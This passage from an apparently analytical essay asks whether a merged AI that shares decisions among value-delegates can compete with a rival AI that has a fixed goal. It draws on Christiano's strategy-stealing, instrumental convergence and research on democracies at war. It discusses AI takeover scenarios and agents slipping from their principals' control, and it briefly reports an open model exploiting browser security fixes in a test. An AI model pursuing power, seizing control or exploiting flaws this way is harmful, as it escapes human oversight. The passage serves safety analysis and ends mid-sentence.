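The lead needed to win also depends on whether attacking is easier than defending. If an attacker needs three times the defender's strength, a pluralist AI with a negotiation share of 5% would be safe for about 32 doublings of steady growth from an equal start. If equal strength is enough, both AIs are in danger from the beginning, and the one that acts first may win. The growth penalty then hardly matters, but a delay of a few hours in answering an attack could be fatal.

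Cyberattacks already show the value of a quick response. Developers often publish a security fix before all users have installed it, and attackers can study the fix to find the weakness. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM 5.3, an AI model that anyone can download, used such fixes to break into six recent versions of the Firefox browser in an offline test, for about $1,000 each. The researchers could not repeat this with Chrome. If the delegates in a merged AI had to approve every security update, each delay would leave the system open to attack for longer, so they would do better to authorize such updates in advance.

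Some threats leave months to respond, but that time can shrink. Gan asks how long a country has to react if another secretly breaks their agreement to pause AI development. In the example, the follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months two years later, because computing power keeps growing. The time left for a response is the catch-up time minus the delay in carrying it out. Two months of deliberation would use up a sixth of the catch-up time at first and more than a third two years later. An AI that monitored a rival under a similar agreement would have to deliberate faster every year to keep the same margin.

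Slowness is much less dangerous if an AI can defend what it has, because it then loses only a share of future growth. Defense may be this strong in space, where long distances give a defender time to prepare. But the pluralist AI couldn't then remove its rival either, so the contest could last for a very long time, and its growth disadvantage would keep compounding.

### Bottlenecks that hide negotiation

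Negotiation slows growth only when the rest of the system has to wait for it. Suppose a training run takes 100 days, and the delegates need five days to agree on the next one. If they begin after the run ends, each cycle takes 105 days, and about 5% of that is negotiation. If they agree while the run is still going, negotiation adds no time. The rival then gains nothing by deciding faster, because its computers are busy for 100 days too. Factories and power plants take longer to build, so even longer negotiations could finish during construction without causing a delay.

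This works only if the delegates can decide before they see the results. A failed run might lead them to reconsider the whole question, and then the computers would stand idle for five days. The delegates could prepare by agreeing on a plan for each likely result, which would take more deliberation but add no delay.

Faster growth could make negotiation hold up the computers. If training took two days and agreement still took five, the computers would sit idle for three days out of every five, raising the share of time lost to negotiation from zero to 60%. Forethought thinks that both AI labor and physical infrastructure could eventually double within weeks. Delegates might agree sooner if each day of delay wasted more, but in the earlier dispute over a block of computing power, they wasted just as much of it even when they agreed sooner.

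A bottleneck can also make delay more harmful if both AIs depend on the same supply. If one factory makes all the advanced chips and sells next year's output to the first buyer, a pluralist AI that spends five days deciding could lose a year's supply. Its negotiation share would still look tiny, because its delegates spent only five days of the year negotiating.

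## Can the system compete now and deliberate later?

Delegates can negotiate during a training run without delaying it, but they have to finish before the next one can start. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed giving competing parties much more time to deliberate. AI systems would gather resources and keep the parties safe while the parties decided, at their own pace, what to use the resources for. Christiano calls this "decoupling deliberation from competition."

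Suppose Alice and Bob are competing, and neither is sure what they ultimately want. They could pause the competition while they think, but they would have to stop fighting and halt any economic development that might give one of them an advantage later. They could compete first and think afterwards, but years of competing would change them both. Under Christiano's proposal, their AIs make the money and fight the wars. Alice and Bob deliberate in safety until they reach a conclusion, then tell the AIs how to use the resources the AIs have gathered. This works if the thinking doesn't slow the AIs down and the competition doesn't influence what Alice and Bob conclude.

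In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* (2023), Christiano described a world where AI systems run companies and fight wars on behalf of humans. He thought this was probably the most desirable world people could actually reach, though not an ideal one. A decision about what kind of beings should succeed humanity would naturally take generations, but AI development takes years, and Christiano wants people to build AI without being forced to decide that quickly.

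In a pluralist merged AI, the delegates would be in the position of Alice and Bob, and other parts of the system would compete with the rival. The delegates would think much faster than humans, but so would the rival.

### Copying the best strategy

Decoupling competition from deliberation depends on an assumption that Christiano (2019) describes in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with unwanted goals might use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous strategy that gains about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holder can decide later what to do with it. For example, an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips first has to earn money and build factories. A group with other goals can do the same and decide later what the factories will make.

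Christiano takes the supporting argument from Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher. If such an AI controls 1% of the world's resources, the humans who control the rest can divide into 99 groups with 1% each. If each group gains influence as effectively as the AI, each should end up with as much as the AI, so the humans keep 99%. Similarly, if the three-view AI held 75% of all resources and its rival 25%, it could act as three systems of the rival's size and expect to keep its 75%. But each part would have to be as effective as the rival, so the three-view AI couldn't keep stopping to wait for the delegates.

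The assumption's name comes from game theory, not from the idea of watching an opponent and copying it. In some symmetrical games, if the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use it too, so no such strategy can exist. One reader of Christiano's post objected that a gunman who decides to copy "shoot first" after his opponent has fired is already dead. Christiano replied to a similar objection that the AI uses whatever procedure the rival used to find its plan, rather than observing the plan itself. This would let the merged AI think of a first strike as early as its rival does, but it would still lose if its delegates had to debate whether to carry it out.

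Christiano considers the assumption a plausible default and lists eleven ways it could fail. These seem the most relevant to a merged AI:

- **Alignment.** It may be easier to build capable AIs with some goals than with others. Christiano thinks this is the most important exception. The delegates would need agents that faithfully gather resources for purposes nobody has chosen yet.
- **Fragility.** A party that cares about living humans has to protect them, and a rival that doesn't care can threaten to release a plague. In the three-view AI, the person-affecting delegate would probably be the most anxious to give in.
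- **Threats.** If 1% of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, the other 99% have no equivalent threat to make.
- **Recklessness.** An AI that doesn't mind if the world ends can take productive risks that others would refuse.
- **Persuasion.** Some values may be easier to spread than others. People might find a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, more persuasive than a subtle one.

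Carlsmith (2025), in the talk *Can goodness compete?*, adds what he calls locust-like values, which favor growing and consuming as fast as possible for its own sake. An AI with such values might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next galaxy 1% faster. A paperclip maximizer would regret the waste, so it and its competitors could agree to slow down. The locust-like AI has no reason to agree because it wants to burn resources. Carlsmith says the danger depends on the physics of space colonization, in which he claims no expertise. One reader estimated about an 80% chance that defenders have the advantage in space, and concluded that ignoring locust-like AIs might lose about 20% of the future's expected value.

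Wei Dai raised a more basic doubt in an exchange with Christiano below the 2019 post. An AI with a fixed goal can use all its intelligence to plan directly for that goal. An AI that serves an undecided user must know which resources the user will value, and if it relies on the user's judgment, the user's mistakes will hold it back. Christiano replied that the user would give a broad instruction, such as to acquire influence that can serve many purposes, and the AI would use its full ability to carry it out. If the user expected the resources other AIs were gathering to be more useful, the AI would do better to gather those instead.

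Dai wasn't satisfied, and compared the situation to playing chess against a superhuman AI. A human can see that the opponent is getting the better position but still not know what to do about it. The only remedy is to let another AI choose every move, with the goal of winning the game. This is less of a problem for a merged AI, because its delegates might be as capable as the agents that work for them. But the comparison still gives the delegates a reason to set goals for their agents and leave the methods to them as far as possible.

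### Standing instructions

The delegates can compete now and deliberate later because they want many of the same things first. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that intelligent agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, because these are useful for almost any final goal. He called this the instrumental convergence thesis. For example, an agent that wants to affect the future usually has a reason to survive until then and to gather resources and knowledge. The total-view delegate wants computing power to simulate large populations and the person-affecting delegate wants it to find cures, so both want as much as they can get until the time comes to use it.

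The delegates can therefore negotiate standing instructions, policies that the system's agents apply without asking again. The instructions might tell the agents to fix security flaws as soon as they find them, to buy computing power whenever they expect it to pay for itself within a year, and to avoid building anything that only one delegate could use. Any decision the instructions don't cover would go back to the delegates.

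Suppose a merged AI has to make 1,000 decisions one after another. The delegates need 1 hour to agree on each decision, which then takes 9 hours to carry out. If they negotiate every decision, they spend 1,000 of 10,000 hours negotiating, a negotiation share of 10%. If standing instructions cover 950 of the decisions, they spend only 50 of 9,050 hours negotiating, or about 0.6%. In the model of steady growth, if the merged AI and its rival started at the same size, then after the rival had doubled 20 times, the merged AI would be a quarter of the rival's size with a 10% share and over 90% of its size with a 0.6% share. Even if the delegates needed another 100 hours to write the instructions, the share would be 1.6%.

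But the 50 remaining decisions would probably be the hardest, because they are the ones where the delegates' ends diverge. The table shows the effect of each taking 20 hours to negotiate instead of one.

| Decisions the delegates negotiate | Time to negotiate | Negotiation share |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 1 hour each | 10% |
| 50 | 1 hour each | 0.6% |
| All 1,000 | 1 hour each for 950, 20 hours each for 50 | 18% |
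| 50 | 20 hours each | 10% |

Twenty hours isn't an extreme assumption. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, teams that debated as equals used about 19 extra turns on tasks that a single agent finished in seven. At that ratio, 9 hours of work would require about 24 hours of debate. Standing instructions would still remove nearly half of the negotiating time. To reduce it much further, the delegates would need a faster way to settle the hard decisions, such as a deadline followed by a lottery.

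An instruction to gain power also can't settle every choice. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines power mathematically and proves that we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. A factory that can make both medical equipment and simulation hardware is more useful than one that can make only medical equipment. But between a factory that can make only medical equipment and one that can make only simulation hardware, neither gives more power in general, so the delegates have to decide between them. Tarsney argues that shared intermediate goals predict behavior better when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-total power. The delegates might therefore agree more readily on an opportunity to defeat the rival outright than on what to build next year.

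Keeping resources flexible can also slow the merged AI's growth. The rival can design every machine for its one purpose, while the merged AI has to favor machines that all its delegates could use. If this made its economy grow 5% more slowly, it would do as much harm as a negotiation share of 5%, and much more than the 0.6% it spent negotiating. The problem should be small at first, since the rival also needs general-purpose chips and power plants while it grows. It would get worse as the rival began building things that serve only its final goal, but the rival would then be spending resources it could have used to grow.

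### Decisions that can't wait

Some decisions can't wait until the contest is over, such as whether to accept a deal with the rival. In the earlier example, the person-affecting delegate valued defeat at 90 points out of 100, because the rival would leave people now alive in comfort, while the total-view delegate valued it at zero. If the rival offered to guarantee that comfort in exchange for surrender, the delegates would disagree about whether to accept, and the rival might make the offer for that reason. The delegates could agree in advance on the worst terms they would accept, but if the rival learned those terms, it would have no reason to offer anything better.

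Waiting can also weaken a party's position in a negotiation. Dai suggested that a party has to make some important decisions early, measured by how much computation it has done rather than by how much time has passed. The concern is that a party that has already worked out what the others are committed to may have little choice but to give way. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, replied that most computation during the contest should be harmless. A party would learn almost nothing about those it might bargain with by designing a better cooling system for computers, and it could put off its decisions for as long as it avoided learning about them. Finnveden had distant civilizations in mind. The merged AI could avoid thinking about those, but it could hardly avoid learning about a rival it was competing with.

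Irreversible acts are another exception. A reader of Christiano's proposal pointed out that competitors would probably race to colonize space, and that some of their ships would end up too far apart to ever communicate again. If the ships left before the delegates had agreed on anything, there would be no way to consult them all later. Christiano expects competitors to reach agreements before then that would keep slow deliberators from losing much, but a fixed-objective rival might refuse to sign. In that case the merged AI could send copies of all its delegates with each ship. It could also instruct nearby ships to hold what they reach unused until it decides what to do with it.

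The design of successors is harder to postpone because AIs may have to improve themselves constantly to keep up. Bostrom argues that an agent has a reason to keep its final goals unchanged, because its future self is then more likely to achieve them. Unlike the desire for resources, this sets the delegates against one another, since each has a reason to want successors that share its own view. A standing instruction could allow upgrades that increase ability but leave every delegate's values and seats alone, though the delegates would need a way to check that an upgrade met those terms. An upgrade that made one delegate a much better negotiator would change the balance between them even if no values changed.

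Competition could also simplify the system's values. Bostrom notes that an agent may drop part of its goals when storing and processing that part takes more resources than it is likely to be worth. The critical-level view might change only a few decisions during the contest, so a successor built for speed might leave it out. Yet the view could matter a great deal afterwards, when the system decides what kinds of people to create.

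The delegates would also disagree about some methods of competing. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) distinguishes wanting some power from wanting it even if getting it greatly harms others. Most people sometimes pursue money, but far fewer would rob a bank for it. The three-view AI's delegates could all want more computing power and still disagree about taking it by force. If a new power source might kill people alive today, the person-affecting delegate might want to forbid it, while the total-view delegate might accept those deaths for a much larger future population.

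Dai gave a more extreme example in the exchange with Christiano. The best way to gain resources might involve running huge numbers of programs that suffer, and a rival might even choose such a method because others couldn't bring themselves to copy it. Christiano was unsure whether this was possible. The delegates could list forbidden methods in their standing instructions so the agents could act without asking. This would save time, but avoiding those methods might still slow the merged AI's growth. When the agents invented methods that weren't on the list, they would have to ask or guess whether they were allowed.

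### When argument is a way of competing

Christiano admits that persuasion doesn't fit neatly into either deliberation or competition. Alice and Bob need to talk because each knows things the other doesn't. But each also has a reason to leave out inconvenient facts and play on the other's fears. Either might then rush to become more intelligent, to manipulate the other or to avoid being manipulated, even if both would rather take their time. Christiano finds this more worrying than the other obstacles to decoupling and doubts it has a clean solution.

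The rival can also join the deliberation. Christiano notes that if an AI's goal is to do whatever a certain person wants, an enemy can change what that person wants instead of attacking the AI. Delegates that remain open to argument have the same weakness, but a rival with a settled goal doesn't. The merged AI could let only its agents communicate with the rival, and have them pass on facts about the rival's factories and weapons but none of its arguments. The delegates would then be safer but might miss some good arguments.

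Alice and Bob could still manipulate each other. Christiano suggests that they could agree to rules against manipulation, or deliberate separately for a long time and then meet again. But one of them might turn hostile while they are apart. To guard against this, they could show each other records of what they had been doing, which should be easier for AI delegates than for people.

Dai replied that a sane civilization would have many people studying how to define manipulation and enforce agreements against it, but that almost nobody was doing this work. Dai also asked Christiano how much of the future's potential value people would lose by deliberating badly, for example by locking in bad ideas. Dai's estimate was easily more than 50%. Christiano guessed 10% from failures that the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10% from failures that are harder to avoid.

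These estimates differ mostly because Dai and Christiano had different expectations about recovery. Dai had seen public debate deteriorate quickly and intelligent acquaintances become certain of false claims, and he believed that competition had kept reasoning from getting worse. Christiano saw little evidence that such decline would be permanent. He worried most that people would use AI to commit themselves irrevocably to a mistaken view, and he was inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment. Though more optimistic than Dai, he considered the problem about as important as AI alignment and guessed that it received between a tenth and a hundredth as much investment.

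These estimates are guesses about humans. AI delegates might reason better, but if one could win the others over through persuasive skill instead of good arguments, the delegates would be competing with each other inside the parliament. The merged AI could limit the damage by showing every argument to all the delegates, so that a third delegate could object to a misleading one. It could also delay any change in a delegate's values until that delegate had considered the opposing case. The delay would do little harm if standing instructions kept the rest of the system running.

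### Power shifts during the talks

Slow deliberation can also destroy the conditions for a fair agreement. Suppose Alice and Bob start talking before either knows who will win the competition. If the competition moves faster than their talks, they may learn who won before they agree on anything. Christiano points out that both would have preferred an early promise to treat each other well, but the winner no longer has a selfish reason to make it.

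An example with invented numbers shows what they lose. Two delegates hold separate resources. When the contest ends, one will have 90 units and the other 10, and each has an equal chance of being the winner. Each values its resources at the square root of the number of units, so an extra unit matters less the more it has. If they leave the result to chance, each can expect an average value of (9.5 + 3.2)/2, or about 6.3. If they promise in advance to share equally, each gets 50 units, worth about 7.1, so both should promise. Once the result is known, however, sharing would reduce the winner's value from 9.5 to 7.1.

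The promise is worth less to some delegates than to others. On the total view, every additional unit might be equally valuable, since each could support as many happy people as the last. The delegate for this view expects 50 units with or without the promise, so it has no reason to agree early. Delegates whose values have diminishing returns would need to offer it something in return.

Christiano suggests that parties with little time could make a minimal agreement, such as not to find out who is winning until they have reached a fuller one. Or they could agree to eventually allocate the resources according to an accurate prediction of how they would have allocated them if they had never learned the result. His strangest suggestion is that the winner, Alice, could wait until technology is much more advanced and then simulate what the loser, Bob, would have done if he had won. If she does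 it carefully, she can't be sure that she isn't in a simulation run by a victorious Bob, who is deciding how generous to be to her. They could then negotiate as if neither knew who had won.

A merged AI has an advantage here because its delegates already have their early agreement. If the terms of the merger fix the critical-level delegate's share at 20%, it keeps that share even if its projects fail during the contest. But the agreement also has to last after the other delegates stop needing that one. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models a similar situation, in which competition among AIs can raise the share that humans receive for cooperating, but the value of that cooperation falls to zero as the AIs stop depending on humans, however many AIs there are. Similarly, a delegate that contributed a fifth of the system's computers at the merger might contribute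 almost nothing new after ten doublings. Its seats would protect it only if the others couldn't change the rules without its consent.

### Who holds the resources

Decoupling leaves the agents that compete with rivals in control of nearly everything the system owns, including its factories and weapons. The delegates hold only a right to decide what happens later. They may reasonably doubt that the agents will hand over the resources, especially since temporary authority can become permanent.

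The agents could stop serving the delegates without planning to betray them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how companies, states and individuals already have incentives to rely more on AI for profit or strategic advantage. It argues that these incentives could eventually lead institutions to stop serving human interests, without any deliberate seizure of power. Something similar could happen in the merged AI if it gave more resources to whichever agents grew fastest. Agents that interpreted their instructions narrowly, or seldom referred decisions back to the delegates, would tend to grow faster than careful ones.

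Bostrom describes one possible safeguard, in which an agent that can change its own goals in a way others can verify makes keeping its earlier promises a final goal. If the merged AI's agents did this, they would have a reason to remain loyal, because they would want to preserve their goals. However, agents that promised to follow their original instructions might resist when the delegates wanted to change those instructions. The agents could instead promise to follow whatever the delegates decided under the agreed rules, but then anyone who gained control of the rules would also gain control of the agents.

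The delegates could also divide control of the resources. Agents might be free to acquire and defend computing power but need the delegates' consent to use more than a small part of it for any final purpose. This would cause little delay during the contest, when the system would be reinvesting most of what it had. Weapons are harder to restrict because the agents need immediate use of them to defend the system, and could then also use them against the delegates. Giving each delegate control of part of the arsenal would make a takeover harder, but if defense required several parts at once, one delegate could leave all the delegates exposed by withholding its part.

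## Have states that share power lost to states ruled by one will?

Wars between democracies and autocracies are the best-studied contests between shared and concentrated power, but they are only a rough guide to a contest between AIs. Democracies tend to be richer than autocracies and to have stronger allies, so their victories may have little to do with how they make decisions. Both kinds of state deliberate at human speed. An autocrat who has to satisfy generals and ministers lacks the single will that an AI with one fixed goal would have. Elected leaders also command armies much as autocrats do, and many democracies concentrate power further in wartime.

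Many observers expected democracies to do badly. Alexis de Tocqueville, the French writer on American democracy, thought them clearly inferior in foreign affairs. After the Union's defeat at Bull Run, General William Tecumseh Sherman doubted that a democracy could supply the discipline an army needs.

Reiter and Stam (2002), in *Democracies at War*, found instead that democracies won more than three quarters of their wars since 1815. Their main analysis covers 197 cases from 66 countries, where each case is one country's part in a war or a phase of a war. They give two explanations. Elected leaders risk losing office if they lose a war, so they mostly start wars they expect to win. Soldiers from societies that value the individual also show more initiative in battle. Reiter and Stam reject the ideas that democracies win because they are richer, because they get more out of their economies,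 or because other democracies come to their aid.

An earlier article, *Democracy, War Initiation, and Victory* (Reiter and Stam, 1998), explains how to test these ideas. If democracies fight better, they should win more often no matter who starts the war. If they choose their wars better, their advantage should be greatest in the wars they start. In the book's data, democracies won 93% of the wars they started and 63% of those where another state attacked them. The gap suggests that democracies choose their wars carefully, although attackers of every kind win more often than defenders.

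### Is democracy the reason?

Desch (2002), in *Democracy and Victory*, argued that a country's form of government hardly affects whether it wins wars. He excluded wars that he considered unfair tests, such as those in which one side was more than twice as strong, an autocratic ally did most of the fighting, or one side had much more at stake.

| Wars since 1815, leaving out draws | Won by the more democratic side | Share |
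|---|---|---|
| At least one clearly democratic state | 23 of 28 | 82% |
| The same, fair tests only | 6 of 9 | 67% |
| One side more democratic than the other | 36 of 51 | 71% |
| The same, fair tests only | 12 of 21 | 57% |

If coin tosses had decided the 21 wars in the last row, the more democratic side would still have had about a one-in-three chance of winning at least 12.

World War II, which some counts treat as a single democratic victory, shows why Desch wanted to separate the cases. In 1940 Germany quickly defeated a group of democracies that had slightly more steel, troops and people than it did. The democracies were later on the winning side, but for most of the war about 85% of the German army was fighting the Soviet Union.

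Desch also reran a simple version of Reiter and Stam's analysis on the fair tests, after correcting what he saw as errors in the data. The effect of democracy was no longer statistically significant, but its estimated size had barely changed, from 0.0359 to 0.0364. It lost significance because 34 cases give a much less precise estimate than 197. Reiter and Stam, among the critics Desch (2003) answered in a second article, *Democracy and Victory*, objected that dropping so many cases had skewed his results. Removing wars against much weaker opponents also removes evidence that democracies choose their opponents well.

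The possibility that something else leads to both democracy and victory is harder to dismiss. Desch points out that wealth, secure borders and strong allies help countries both become democratic and win wars. Britain has won 35 of its roughly 43 wars since 1648, and it was fighting long before it became a democracy. France, which had fewer of these advantages, won 18 of 31. Britain, Israel and the United States account for about three quarters of the victories by the most democratic states, so the overall pattern may depend heavily on their circumstances.

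Reiter and Stam left out wars that ended in a draw. When Downes (2009) added them in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?*, democracies were no longer significantly more likely to win, whether they had attacked or defended. One of the added draws was the Vietnam War. Downes found that senior American officials escalated the war even though they expected escalation to bring a long and costly stalemate.

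In their reply, *Another Skirmish in the Battle over Democracies and War* (Reiter, Stam and Downes, 2009), Reiter and Stam argued that states that are partly democratic and partly autocratic do worse in war than either full democracies or full autocracies. Desch had suggested that such states do badly because many of them are changing their system of government. If so, a merged AI might be weakest while it was changing its decision rules, whether it was moving toward sharing power or away from it.

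Reiter (2010), in *A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory*, accepted that Vietnam might be an exception and defended judging victory by whether an army achieved its military goals. Critics wanted to count some Israeli victories as draws because they brought few lasting benefits. By that standard, Germany's 1940 victory over France would become a defeat, and many other autocratic victories would no longer count as victories.

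Casualty figures test whether democracies fight better more directly than a list of winners does. A loss-exchange ratio divides the casualties an army suffers by the casualties it inflicts, so a lower number is better. Winners' ratios vary widely. The United States had a ratio below 0.03 in the 1991 Gulf War, while the Soviet Union had a ratio above 5 when it defeated Finland in 1940. In wars between 1816 and 1990, democracies, autocracies and mixed states all had typical ratios close to 1. Democracy had no significant effect on the ratio once researchers took power, terrain, strategy and troop quality into account. This counts against the claim that democratic soldiers fight better. It also weakens the claim that democracies pick easy opponents, since weak opponents should inflict fewer losses.

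Coalition size may explain much of democracies' remaining advantage. Graham, Gartzke and Fariss (2015), in *The Bar Fight Theory of International Conflict*, studied wars and smaller military disputes from 1816 to 2000 and found that democracies fight alongside larger coalitions, which are more likely to win. Coalition size accounts for most of the link between democracy and victory, and for all of it in some versions of the analysis.

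The dispute is about whether democracy helps states win wars, and even Desch doesn't think it is a particular handicap. Sharing power has therefore not been ruinous for states, which is mildly reassuring about a pluralist merged AI. But a growth penalty would hardly show up in wars between states. At the pace countries have recently grown, a negotiation share of 20% would leave a country less than 1% smaller after a two-year war than it would otherwise have been.

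### Why democracies do worse in long wars

Democracies have a worse record in long wars. Nakao (*Democratic Victory and War Duration*, 2022) counted 33 wars that democracies fought between 1816 and 2007, including three that turned into a different kind of war.

| Length of war | Wars | Won | Drawn | Lost | Changed type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 18 months | 26 | 20 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 18 months or more | 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

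Seven long wars are too few to establish much. Selection probably also explains some of the difference, because democracies tend to plan for quick victories, and those still fighting after 18 months are the ones whose plans failed.

Nakao offers two other explanations, based on a model in which neither side knows which of them is stronger. A stalemate is more likely if the democracy is the weaker side, so every indecisive battle lowers its confidence. Suppose it starts out 80% sure that it is stronger. If it is right, each month has an 80% chance of passing without a decisive battle, and if it is wrong, a 90% chance. After T indecisive months, its confidence is

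1/(1 + 0.25 × (0.9/0.8)^T)

This falls to 49% after a year and 32% after 18 months.

In Nakao's first explanation, voters punish a leader who gives up the war's original aims too soon. Political scientists call this punishment an audience cost. Because of it, a democratic leader whose war is going badly fights for longer than they otherwise would, until public support has fallen far enough for them to concede.

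In the second explanation, the length of the war causes the defeat. As soldiers lose confidence, more of them choose to avoid their missions, and the democracy becomes less likely to win each battle.

Both versions of the model predict that democracies will prefer quick, decisive campaigns, while autocracies may sometimes gain by prolonging a war. Evidence about strategy fits these predictions but can't show which explanation is right. The published version of *Democratic victory and war duration* (Nakao 2026) concludes that both may be right.

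Neither explanation involves slow decisions, so the record of long wars isn't evidence that the disadvantage of deliberation compounds. An AI's agents might not lose heart as soldiers do, but its delegates could still disagree about when to give up. Suppose victory is again worth 100 points to each delegate, while defeat is worth 0 to the total delegate, 40 to the critical-level delegate and 90 to the person-affecting delegate. Suppose also that each loses 5 points by fighting on, that the stronger side eventually wins, and that the delegates' confidence falls according to the formula above.

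| Delegate | Gives up when the chance of victory falls below | Months of stalemate |
|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting | 50% | 12 |
| Critical-level | 8% | 33 |
| Total | 5% | 37 |

If any delegate could end the contest, the merged AI would surrender after 12 months, so a patient rival could win by waiting. If surrender required every delegate's consent, the AI would fight for 37 months, long after two of its three delegates wanted to stop. The values and beliefs are the same in both cases, so the merger agreement should specify who must consent to continuing a contest as well as to starting one.

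### Choosing fights carefully

If sharing power makes states more careful about starting wars, that could make up for slower decisions, but only part of this benefit seems likely to carry over to a merged AI. Elected leaders are careful because they could lose office, whereas a delegate may hold its seats permanently. Desch doubts that fear of losing power sets democracies apart, because a defeated autocrat may face prison or death. A merged AI's caution would have to come from a rule that delegates must consent to an attack. The person-affecting delegate gains only 10 points by turning defeat into victory, so it would probably refuse to risk much to win.

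Democracies may also be more cautious because their leaders have better information. Reiter argues that these leaders hear more honest advice because they promote officers on merit and don't punish them for bad news. A free press also exposes weak plans. Delegates with different values would likewise have reasons to look for flaws in one another's plans. However, this advantage depends partly on human dictators getting dishonest advice, and a fixed-objective rival might not have that problem. Copies of an AI that share one goal have no careers to protect, and the rival could assign some of them to argue against every plan.

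States often have to choose between secrecy and debate. Reiter and Stam argue that when democratic governments act covertly, they become more like undemocratic ones and enter ventures that are bound to fail. A merged AI might not have to choose, because all its delegates could examine a secret plan without the rival finding out, as long as none of them leaked it.

Internal bargaining can also lead to reckless decisions. According to Downes, President Lyndon Johnson escalated in Vietnam partly because he feared that a backlash against withdrawal would destroy his Great Society domestic legislation. Similarly, the critical-level delegate might vote for an unwise attack in return for a larger share of the computing power.

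Even sound caution helps only when the merged AI can choose whether to fight, and not when the rival attacks first.

### Attracting allies

An ability to attract allies would be more useful, at least while there are still other AIs to recruit. Graham and colleagues suggest that democracies may find it easier to join coalitions because they fight for things that victors can share without each getting much less. In a merged AI, how easily the gains could be shared would depend on the delegate. The person-affecting delegate might need only a small part of the universe to care for people now alive, so it could be generous to allies, but the total-view delegate would count every unit of computing power given away as a loss.

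Allies also have to trust each other. The political scientist Ajin Choi, another of Desch's critics in the 2003 exchange, credited the success of democratic alliances to open institutions and to veto players, the people or bodies whose consent a government needs to change policy. If all the delegates had to approve leaving an alliance, a partner could be fairly confident the merged AI would stay. This would partly make up for the uncertainty about its future values, because its treaties could be harder to change than its values.

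A fixed-objective rival could make a similar promise if others could read its code. But it could not give an ally a say in its ultimate goals and still have a fixed objective. A merged AI could give the ally a delegate in its negotiations, though more parties would then have to agree. It might do better to offer most allies a treaty and give delegates only to those that bring a lot of resources.

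The historical evidence doesn't show that allies need the same form of government. Desch found only one war since 1815 won by a coalition made up entirely of democracies, the 1956 Sinai War, and even that victory is debatable. Most victorious democracies with allies had at least one non-democratic ally. A pluralist AI might likewise find its most useful allies among AIs that each pursue a single goal.

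### Bargaining strength from needing consent

Needing consent can also help a negotiator get better terms. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that being unable to concede can be an advantage in bargaining. If the other side knows that a legislature will reject any offer below a certain minimum, the government's negotiator can refuse a lower one without seeming to bluff.

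The political scientist Robert Putnam developed this idea in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). He described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain with each other and with the people at home who must approve the result. Putnam used the term "win-set" for the set of agreements those people would approve. A smaller win-set can bring a better deal, but it also makes it more likely that there will be no deal.

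Suppose a merged AI and its rival are dividing 100 units of resources, and the rival will fight unless it gets at least 30. If the total-view delegate could decide alone, it would accept as little as 40, so the merged AI could get anywhere from 40 to 70. If the two sides settle in the middle, it gets 55. If the critical-level delegate must also consent and insists on at least 60, the range shrinks to 60 to 70 and the midpoint rises to 65, so the second veto gains the merged AI 10 units. But if the critical-level delegate insists on 75, no agreement is possible.

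The same effect can deter an attack. In Nakao's model, an autocracy may give up immediately if it expects voters to keep the democracy fighting for a long time. The deterrent depends on how strong public support is at the start of the fighting and how long it would last.

This advantage should carry over to a merged AI more directly than caution does, because the AI could let its rival inspect the rule that requires consent. The rival would also have to believe that the delegates couldn't secretly change the rule. But a fixed-objective AI can commit itself without delegates. It could modify itself to never accept less than 50 units, and if the merged AI was already committed to getting 60, they would fight.

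A veto can also become outdated as the contest continues. If the rival grew until it would fight if offered less than 45 units, the critical-level delegate's demand for 60 would now rule out a deal. The delegates would then have to negotiate a lower demand while the rival kept growing.

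## Would pressure from rivals push a pluralist AI to centralize?

If vetoes keep blocking decisions while a rival grows, a pluralist merged AI can stop asking some of its delegates for consent. Pressure from rivals could lead to centralized AIs in three ways:

- **Elimination.** Rivals defeat the AIs that go on sharing power, and only centralized ones survive.
- **Choice.** The delegates agree that they can no longer afford to consult everyone.
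- **Takeover.** One faction uses the danger to seize control from the others.

A safeguard against one of these outcomes can make another more likely. If every delegate had to consent to any change in the decision rules, a faction would find it hard to take over legally, but the AI might be unable to speed up its decisions in time to survive.

### Elimination

Elimination can lower the share of pluralist AIs even if no AI changes its decision rules. Suppose there are 100 pluralist AIs and 100 centralized ones, and in each round of competition 15% of the pluralist AIs fail, compared with 10% of the centralized ones. After ten rounds, about 20 pluralist and 35 centralized AIs remain. After twenty rounds, about 4 and 12 remain, so the pluralist share has fallen from a half to a quarter.

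The argument that agents which ignore other parties' input win long competitions requires many contests, and it requires that sharing power makes an agent more likely to fail. The record of wars between democracies and autocracies shows no clear difference in failure rates from sharing power. A merged AI facing a single rival may also have only one contest.

Elimination also makes evidence about centralization hard to interpret. If most of the systems that survive a dangerous period are centralized, the danger may have made them centralize, or it may have destroyed the systems that weren't centralized. Researchers have to follow the same systems over time to tell which happened.

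### When delegates choose to need less consent

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked how a group should choose its own decision rule. Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* describes a person who must choose a rule before knowing which decisions will come up. Requiring more people to agree makes decisions that harm this person less likely, but everyone then spends more time and effort bargaining. The best rule minimizes the combined burden of harmful decisions and bargaining. Buchanan and Tullock found no general reason why it should be a simple majority.

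They drew the costs as curves and gave no formula, but an invented one can show the effect of urgency. Suppose a merged AI has ten delegates, and k of them must consent to each decision. Let the cost of being overruled be (10 − k)², which is zero if everyone must consent. Let the cost of reaching agreement be s × k², where s is higher when delay does more harm. The total cost is

(10 − k)² + s × k²

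As k rises, the cost of being overruled falls at a rate of 2(10 − k), and the cost of agreement rises at a rate of 2sk. The total is lowest when the two rates are equal, which gives

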